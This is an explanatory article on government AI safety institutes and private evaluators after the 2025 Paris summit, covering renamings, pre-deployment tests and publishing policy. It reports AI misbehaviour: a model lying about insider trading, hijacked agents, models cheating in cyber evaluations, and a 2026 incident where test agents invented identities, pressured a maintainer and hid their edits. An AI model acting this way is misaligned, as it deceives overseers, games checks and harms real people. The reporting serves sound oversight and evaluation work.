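# AI safety institutes and third-party evaluators after the Paris summit of February 2025

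## The institutes, the private evaluators and what happened in Paris

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without any power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in late 2023, and several other governments followed. A few private organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, do similar work. They are called third-party evaluators because they are part of neither government nor the company whose model they test. In February 2025 world leaders met in Paris for an AI summit that put investment and opportunity ahead of safety. Within ten months the British institute, the American institute and the international network that linked them had all dropped "safety" from their names.

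An institute can change its name without changing its work. Whether the work changed depends on which risks the institutes study, how much money and how many staff they have, which models they can access, and what they are free to publish. Identifying changes in these requires knowing what the institutes were doing before Paris, so we start there.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

The British government launched its institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* traces the institute back through two earlier names, the Foundation Model Taskforce and the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI, and three jobs: evaluating models, doing basic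 safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public.

An evaluation, in this field, is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Ministers listed four areas for the first evaluations: misuse risk, loss-of-control risk, harm to society (such as bias and manipulation), and the strength of the safeguards that developers build into their models. The first two matter most for what came later. Misuse risk is the risk that people use a model to do harm, for instance in a cyber-attack or in making a biological weapon. Loss-of-control risk is the risk that the model itself acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, for instance by deceiving them or copying itself elsewhere.

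The UK government had two reasons for a state institute to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). First, most testing took place inside the companies that made the models, and no outsider could verify the results. Second, some tests bear on national security, and only governments hold the secret information needed for them. In its paper, the government also said that the institute would not regulate, certify any system as safe, or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

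On the summit's second day, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, endorsed testing models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) uses soft wording, saying that participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating. Axios, in *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023), pointed out that nobody had specified which models would be tested or when.

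The American institute came out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and sat inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the same ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition" to build an international network (UK government, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, 2024). By early 2025 Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and Canada had institutes too, and the EU had given the role to its new AI Office, according to *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025), a commentary for the European Policy Centre in Brussels.

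### How a pre-deployment test works

In pre-deployment testing, outsiders evaluate a model before its public release, starting with an agreement that the company is free to refuse. On 29 August 2024 the US institute signed separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under these memoranda, which NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their release and suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the memoranda are not legally binding.

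The US and UK institutes, for example, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 for a limited period before its release on 5 December 2024. OpenAI had trained the model with reinforcement learning to reason through a chain of thought (OpenAI, 2024). The version the institutes received lacked some of the protections planned for the public one. It also had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output, and a model that fails a task because of a formatting error looks less capable than it is.

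Much of the work therefore went into the testing setup. For many tasks, the testers ran o1 as an agent. Their software sent the model a task and a list of tools, and the model replied with a command. The software ran that command in a sealed virtual machine and sent back the result. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe five stages. Staff first tried the evaluations on practice tasks and read through the results for faults. They then adjusted prompts and environments, ran the full set, returned to the practice tasks to fix remaining bugs, and ran everything again.

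The tasks covered cyber capabilities, biology, and software and AI development, and each institute used its own set. For cyber, the US institute took 40 "capture the flag" challenges from public hacking competitions, in which the contestant must break into a system and find a hidden string of text. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. o1 solved 45% of the challenges, while the best of four earlier models solved 35%.

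That is 18 challenges against 14, with a standard error of about eight percentage points on each figure, so the gap by itself is weak evidence. Which challenges each model solved is better evidence, because o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved and three more, all in cryptography.

The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them written privately so that the answers were less likely to be in the models' training data. On challenges at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years in the job, o1 solved 36% and the best earlier model 46%. The two institutes therefore ranked o1 differently against earlier models, although the UK institute considered it within the margin of error of the best of them on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On machine-learning tasks, the US institute found almost no difference, with o1 achieving 48% of the best human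 improvement and the top earlier model 49%. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* described the overall results as roughly on par with those of earlier models, except in cryptography.

These scores are now out of date. By spring 2026 the British institute, since renamed the UK AI Security Institute, was reporting on GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of its multi-step cyber-attack simulations.

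The o1 exercise measured only capabilities. A fuller test also covers safeguards. In such a test, experts try to persuade or trick the model into giving help that its developer has trained it to refuse, which is called jailbreaking. The UK institute had tested publicly available models this way in April 2024 and found that even basic jailbreaks worked. Safeguards have improved since, but the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* still describes every system tested as vulnerable to some form of bypass.

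The depth of a test depends largely on the time available. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* sets out three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, staff spend another week or two on tests that need more human effort. The top tier takes several weeks and can include "human uplift" studies, which measure whether people do better at a task with the model than with, for example, an internet search. The institute described this arrangement as a pilot and an ideal, and acknowledged that it had not had time to establish the upper limit of o1's abilities.

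The institutes then gave OpenAI their findings before the release, but they had no further influence, since neither could delay it. OpenAI published its own safety report on release day, and the institutes' summary appeared thirteen days later, on 18 December.

The UK AI Safety Institute withheld its biology results, which was consistent with its stated policy. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) sets out a policy of keeping the details of its methods confidential, to prevent gaming of the tests, and releasing only a selection of results. Even so, the o1 report runs to dozens of pages and gives task-by-task success rates for the US cyber challenges. It is a useful yardstick for what the institutes published afterwards. The report also warns against taking the results as a sign that o1 was "safe or appropriate for release".

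### The private evaluators

Private groups were involved from the start. For the Bletchley summit, the UK AI Safety Institute worked with METR, a research organisation formerly called ARC Evals, and with Apollo Research on demonstrations of what AI agents might do unsupervised. METR showed an agent that planned a phishing attack on a volunteer student and drafted the email, but could not finish setting up an account to send it from. Apollo put a model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio, told it that insider trading was illegal, and then gave it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time, and often lied about it to its simulated manager. The institute cautioned that this was a single example and could not show how likely such behaviour is in real use. Both groups later tested frontier models for developers, without a government mandate.

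### The network

The network that the Seoul signatories had hoped for met for the first time in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. It had ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US institute took the chair. In their *Mission Statement* (2024) the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes chose four areas of work:

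- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI;
- testing, including joint exercises and common good practice;
- guidance, chiefly shared ways of interpreting test results;
- inclusion, meaning the sharing of information and tools with countries at all levels of development.

Nearly every item in the statement comes with an "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and no member took on a duty to share anything.

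The first joint test was also modest. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. The main lesson, NIST reported in its fact sheet on the network's launch (2024), was that small differences in method could shift the results. Members and private funders also pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as faked images. In the same fact sheet, NIST announced an American taskforce, led by the US institute, to test models for national security risks, so the emphasis on national security predated the change of administration.

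The members planned a broader joint test in time for the next summit, in Paris.

### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Britain's earlier summit, at Bletchley, had been called the AI Safety Summit. In *France's AI Action Summit*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, took "action" to mean adoption. The programme ranged from innovation and investment to culture, the environment and access for poorer countries. Paris drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, while Bletchley had a cap of 100 participants from some 30 countries. President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI.

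The American vice president, JD Vance, was blunter about the change than his hosts. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," he told the summit, saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He said that American AI would remain the world's gold standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that the administration would follow a "pro-worker" path. But he also denied that "all concerns about safety go out the window", as quoted in Hodges's approving opinion piece, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025).

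The choice of US delegates was consistent with the speech. Shortly before the summit, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported, citing three unnamed sources, that no technical staff from the US institute would attend. The administration had cancelled trips by officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments. Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would attend instead. The institute's absence mattered because it chaired the network, which had been working towards Paris since November. By then, President Trump had also rescinded the Biden order that led to the institute's creation.

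The text of the closing declaration published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists sixty countries and blocs as signatories; later counts are slightly higher. In the declaration's one short paragraph on safety, the signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep working on transparency and on risks to "information integrity". They mention neither the institutes nor the network. Eight of the network's ten members signed, as did China. The United States and the United Kingdom, the two members with the oldest institutes, declined.

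Britain and the United States declined to sign for different reasons. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) quotes a spokesman for the British prime minister, who complained that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and left "harder questions" on national security unanswered. CSIS reported that the United States objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the language on inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Torchio adds that it also objected to a role for the United Nations and to references to existential risk. The published text contains no references to existential risk, so if she is right, the Americans must have been objecting to a draft.

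### What observers expected

Many people liked the new agenda. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised Vance for having "reset the global dialogue". Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who gave the opening keynote, called the summit "quite an energizing" one and asked for guardrails that would still protect innovation. Even Torchio, who thought the summit had failed on safety, called Macron's wider ambitions commendable and saw an opportunity for Europe in an approach that combined safety with growth.

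In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet warned of a long freeze in safety work. They complained that the hosts had sidelined the International AI Safety Report, the work of about 100 scientists, and had left off the programme any follow-up from the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. But they were hopeful about Britain. They took its refusal to sign and its continued funding of the institute as signs that it might defend the Bletchley legacy, perhaps in a "risk management bloc" with the EU.

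Torchio interpreted the same refusal in the opposite way. She grouped Britain with the United States in a "troubling crisis of multilateralism", and left open whether Paris would prove the "death knell" of international AI governance. In *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) expected safety to keep some role, but economic competition to be lawmakers' new "North Star".

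People voiced more worries than predictions about the institutes themselves. At the side events, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford HAI heard people ask whether the United States would keep its leading place among the institutes, and worry that bold commitments would become merely symbolic. CSIS heard a more definite rumour that the US institute would soon drop "safety" from its name. The British institute did so on 14 February, three days after the summit closed.

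## The American institute: two new names and less published work

Staff at the American institute did not learn its fate until June 2025. After revoking the Biden order, President Trump asked for a new AI action plan within 180 days, as CSIS noted in *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. Until that plan arrived, the institute had no settled policy to work from. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left early in 2025. Staff at NIST, the institute's parent agency, feared layoffs by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office.

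In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the institute had narrowly escaped major DOGE cuts. Two unnamed sources told Axios the new name, and one had seen an early draft of the press release. In that draft, the institute kept largely the same responsibilities, including work with other countries.

The draft name lasted less than a week. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

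### Lutnick's statement

Lutnick's words were combative. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he said CAISI would keep commercial AI systems "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language somewhat contradictory. It is also unclear which limits Lutnick meant, since the old institute had no power to regulate.

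The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for CAISI, which include much of the institute's old work. CAISI would sign voluntary agreements with developers, as the institute had done with OpenAI and Anthropic. It would lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, such as those related to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would write guidelines, help industry develop voluntary standards, and work out test methods with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, as the taskforce of November 2024 was meant to do. It would also stay inside NIST.

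Most of the additions concern other countries. The department told CAISI to assess "adversary" AI systems as well as American ones, to look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, and to study the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. CAISI was also to defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. This was an odd brief for the chair of a network whose members had set out six months earlier to find common ground on testing, although a body can share test methods with its allies while lobbying against their laws.

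The department did not list what it was dropping. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, Kelly had described an institute concerned with reducing the risks of models and had emphasized watermarking, which marks AI-made content so that people can identify it. The six tasks include neither watermarking nor the network, and they do not name loss-of-control risk. CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks", and the only phrase close to loss of control, "covert, malicious behavior", refers to adversaries' systems. The list does not clearly cover an American model that deceives its own developer, although a general promise to find "vulnerabilities and threats" in American and foreign systems could include one.

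Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes him as saying that lawmakers now had to give CAISI enough resources and authority. Carvao (2025) argued in a second article, in July, that the new name marked "a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards innovation, speed and competitiveness.

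Carson has the better case on the tests. Like the new list, the o1 exercise of December 2024 did not cover deception or loss of control, so the list kept most of what the institute had been testing in public. But Carvao is right that the purpose had changed, and the institute's next big report shows how.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

The action plan directed CAISI to research frontier models from China and publish the results. On 30 September 2025, CAISI released an evaluation of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable R1 model had surprised the industry in January.

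NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The evaluation used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), 13 of which measured performance. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

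The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. CAISI also concluded that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, despite the company's reputation for low prices. The supporting figure comes from a single American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5 mini. It performed about as well as the best DeepSeek model and cost 35% less on average. This helps buyers who can choose any model, but it does not show that American models are generally cheaper.

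The gap was wider on security. In an agent hijacking attack, someone plants malicious instructions in material that an AI agent will read while working for a user, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The testers also made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them and the American models with 8%.

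CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives DeepSeek's rate as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2 to 3% for the American models. The fourfold gap therefore fits the answers in Chinese, while the gap in English was closer to double.

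Lutnick summarized the results as "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's staff were more careful. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes their disclaimers that the results were preliminary, that the measurements had known "methodological limitations", and that nobody should take the report as claiming that one model was better than another.

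Eric Hartford, a developer of uncensored open models who therefore has a stake in the matter, called the evaluation a political hit piece. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he objected that outsiders could not reproduce results from private benchmarks. That is true, though keeping tasks private also keeps the answers out of a model's training data. He said that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with any other open models, but gpt-oss, one of the four American models in the comparison, is open. He also complained that CAISI did not explain how it reached its claim about the price per token (the unit of text by which companies charge), but the published claim was about the cost of reaching a given level of performance.

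Hartford's best argument is that CAISI blurred two ways of using DeepSeek. The company's app sends users' data to servers in China, but a model downloaded and run on a user's own computer sends nothing. CAISI nonetheless counted downloads, which had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, as evidence of a growing national security risk. Hartford also stressed that the evaluation contained no evidence of backdoors, which Lutnick had told CAISI to look for. These objections don't undermine the hijacking and jailbreaking results, because those weaknesses matter wherever the model runs.

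CAISI also evaluated later Chinese models. In November 2025 it judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In May 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that the United States led China by roughly eight months. Like the o1 report, these reports were detailed and technical, but they covered foreign competitors, while the o1 report had given the American public information about an American model released two weeks earlier.

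### Two directors and an order to stop publishing

Collin Burns became the institute's director in April 2026 and left within days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in a legal battle with the company, which had told the Pentagon that its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in the first Trump administration.

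Fall resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, and the department said it expected to name a new director within weeks. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* reported that Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, would do both jobs in the meantime. He was still doing both in November.

During Fall's short tenure, the administration reportedly directed CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading models. Hsiao (2026) relayed this claim on 10 June, in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, from a Wall Street Journal story based on several unnamed people.

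Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on 30 June in a letter asking the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He based his argument more on competition with China than on safety. He wrote that publishing findings helps American researchers build better models and tests, and warns businesses away from unsafe Chinese products. His example was the May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to the letter's footnotes (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

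The halt was only partial, at least at first. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on another Chinese model, is dated 8 July but must have come out no earlier than 17 July, because it gives the company's market value as of that day. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at its release, with overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

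The cyber tests in this report were much harder than those given to o1. In one of them, ExploitBench, the model receives a flawed version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. It must build the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark covers 41 real flaws, and the score depends on how far each attack gets, from a simple crash to running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%.

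So CAISI was still publishing capability scores for leading American models in July, but only for comparison with a Chinese one. It had also tested those American models without some of the safeguards that are always on in the public versions. This suggests the companies were still giving CAISI special access, regardless of what it was allowed to publish. DigiTimes, the trade publication that carried Hsiao's article, had also reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the US government early access to unreleased models.

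The June order may have exempted reports on Chinese models, or officials may have taken some weeks to enforce it. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, stated without qualification that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

### Classified tests

The reported halt came around the time Trump handed a large part of frontier testing to other agencies. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It directed the Secretary of the Treasury and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, none of whom runs the institute, to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models.

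The procedure begins when the director of the NSA decides that a model has crossed a secret threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model". If the developer has chosen to take part, the government then asks for access to the model for up to 30 days before its release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. According to Budd's letter, the NSA director also decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

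There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed account of how a model breaks into software could help an attacker, and the British institute withheld its biology results on o1 even when publishing was the norm. Budd also acknowledged that the NSA has expertise in cyber-attacks that a small office at NIST can't match. But secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert checks either step. There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

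Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. They have secure buildings and do not depend on money from the developers. She also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. She accepts that an extra assessor would require more time and money, but thinks this is manageable because these centres already work for the Department of Defense.

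The administration has also kept its wider arrangements with the companies from public view. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a new process that could influence how companies develop advanced AI, with many of its details confidential. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents on the voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The White House's cyber office still declined to hand over key documents at the end of October, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

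The institute still has a role in testing models before release, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). It is hard to say how large that role is because the framework is unpublished.

### Another name, and a line to the White House

The second renaming had less to do with the institute than the first. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of a new era. By 12 October CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In AI research, "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human, but here it is just the president's preferred term for AI. The new name therefore does not show that the institute has started working on the risks of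 such systems.

A change in the chain of command matters more. In April, the same month Burns joined and left, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help run the institute, according to Reuters' summary of a report in The Information. They were Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The invitation would explain why Budd addressed his June letter to them and not to Lutnick. In October the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

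Two former government officials told the Associated Press in November that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the AP that the administration might politicise decisions on matters as serious as bioweapons, and might alter or mute findings to suit the AI companies. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

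Nobody has produced an example of an altered finding, but the halt to publication makes the critics' worry much harder to dismiss. When Lutnick oversold the DeepSeek results in 2025, anyone could read the report and see that it claimed less. If an official did the same with an unpublished evaluation, outsiders could not check the claim.

The case for closeness depends on whether the institute gets more money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase its funding and support, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants Congress to make it a permanent part of NIST. ABC News puts the institute's current allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

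## The British institute's new name and the network it now coordinates

The British institute changed its name nearly four months before the American one did. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and kept its initials, AISI.

The UK government said in that day's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on issues including how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The institute would also assess frontier models with the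 Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Kyle announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day, covering the use of AI in public services and scientific research. The government's new Sovereign AI unit, not the institute, was responsible for the agreement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would also keep working with the institute on evaluations.

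Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, said that its focus had been on security from the start.

### What Kyle dropped and what he kept

Kyle's claim was slightly inaccurate even when he made it. In 2023 ministers had listed harm to society, including bias, among the four areas for the institute's first evaluations, and Kyle was now removing bias. In a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other parts of his department would deal with bias, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also ruled out work on freedom of speech, but this took nothing away from the institute because the subject had never been on the 2023 list. He may have had an American audience in mind, since Vance had insisted in Paris three days before Kyle's claim that AI must stay free of ideological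 bias.

The institute continued the rest of its work on AI's effects on society, and has since published studies of how chatbots persuade people, whether they misinform voters, and how the phrasing of a question can make a model more likely to flatter the user.

Loss-of-control risk does not appear in the press release, which focuses on criminals, hackers and hostile states. But Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control", and called the loss of such control potentially catastrophic. He repeated the point to Onwurah, writing that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. By contrast, the six tasks Lutnick gave the American institute in June did not name loss of control.

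### Research on loss of control since Munich

The institute's publications since then bear Kyle out on this point. If anything, it has published more on loss of control than before.

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released RepliBench, a set of tasks that measures the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December and based on two years of evaluations, has separate chapters on loss of control and on effects on society. Models' success rate on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but AISI attached large caveats to this result. The tests took place in simplified environments, and even a perfect score would not mean that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to. Models were best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and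 struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access.

The o1 exercise of December 2024 did not cover models' behaviour, including whether they would try. By November 2025 the institute was publishing results on this question from tests of three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. In April 2026 it reported on whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

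AISI's July 2026 study *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* shows why this matters for capability tests too. Researchers had a language model read the full record of each cyber test and flag any action outside the rules, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system that was not the target. Every model tested sometimes tried to cheat. When the researchers asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, so the institute thinks training methods matter more than raw ability.

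The institute also funds outside research through its Alignment Project, launched in 2025, which supports work on making AI systems act as people intend. In February 2026, ministers announced a £27 million fund, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). They said a second round was due to open. AISI's web page *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", although the institute still expected to run other academic grants.

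The institute had just over 30 researchers on its technical team in May 2024 and now reports more than 100 technical staff.

### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in early August, the institute had been comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent must break into, and had run seven models through them 122 times in total. As was standard in its cyber tests, staff had left internet access open and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

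Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left.

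The other two actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 therefore acted outside its remit in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These figures are not reliable rates of misbehaviour, because the runs were not independent and most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort.

The set-up also contributed to this behaviour. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. But in other runs an agent behaved the same way even though it had all the instructions it needed. The institute could not establish how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. It found no resulting harm.

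This closely fits the 2023 description of loss-of-control risk, since nobody had asked the model to deceive anyone. The institute admitted that it had not revisited its policy on internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It has since promised tighter access and live monitoring, and said it intended to have METR review the incident. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse of the National Cyber Security Centre, who warned that detecting such behaviour after the fact "will not be enough".

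### The dispute over "security"

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, had a different worry about the new name. Khlaaf (2025) took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence. She welcomed the prospect of the institute investigating the dangers, such as models that attackers can hack or whose sensitive training data they can extract. But she feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would clear these systems before they were ready. She wanted evaluations insulated from partnerships with industry.

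Hogarth replied, in effect, that the new name described work the institute was already doing. That is largely true of its testing, since the o1 exercise had already centred on cyber-attacks and biology, but less so of its original remit, which included bias.

The public record does not support the charge that the institute's scrutiny is superficial, at least for general-purpose models. An institute that wanted to be lenient with Anthropic and OpenAI would probably not have published the incident report. But Khlaaf was writing about military uses, and the institute's blog lists no evaluation of a military system, so her main concern has not been publicly tested.

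Her point about independence has held up better. The institute has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic support the Alignment Project, and the institute tests their models. Their money goes to outside researchers, which limits the conflict of interest. The institute and its partners abroad also depend on the companies for access to their models, which is a more serious problem.

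### A network for measurement

The international network's first joint test had shown that small differences in method could shift the results. In July 2025 AISI reported on a joint exercise to improve methods of testing AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Differences in method are a bigger problem with agents, because testers must choose the tools and the simulated environment as well as the questions.

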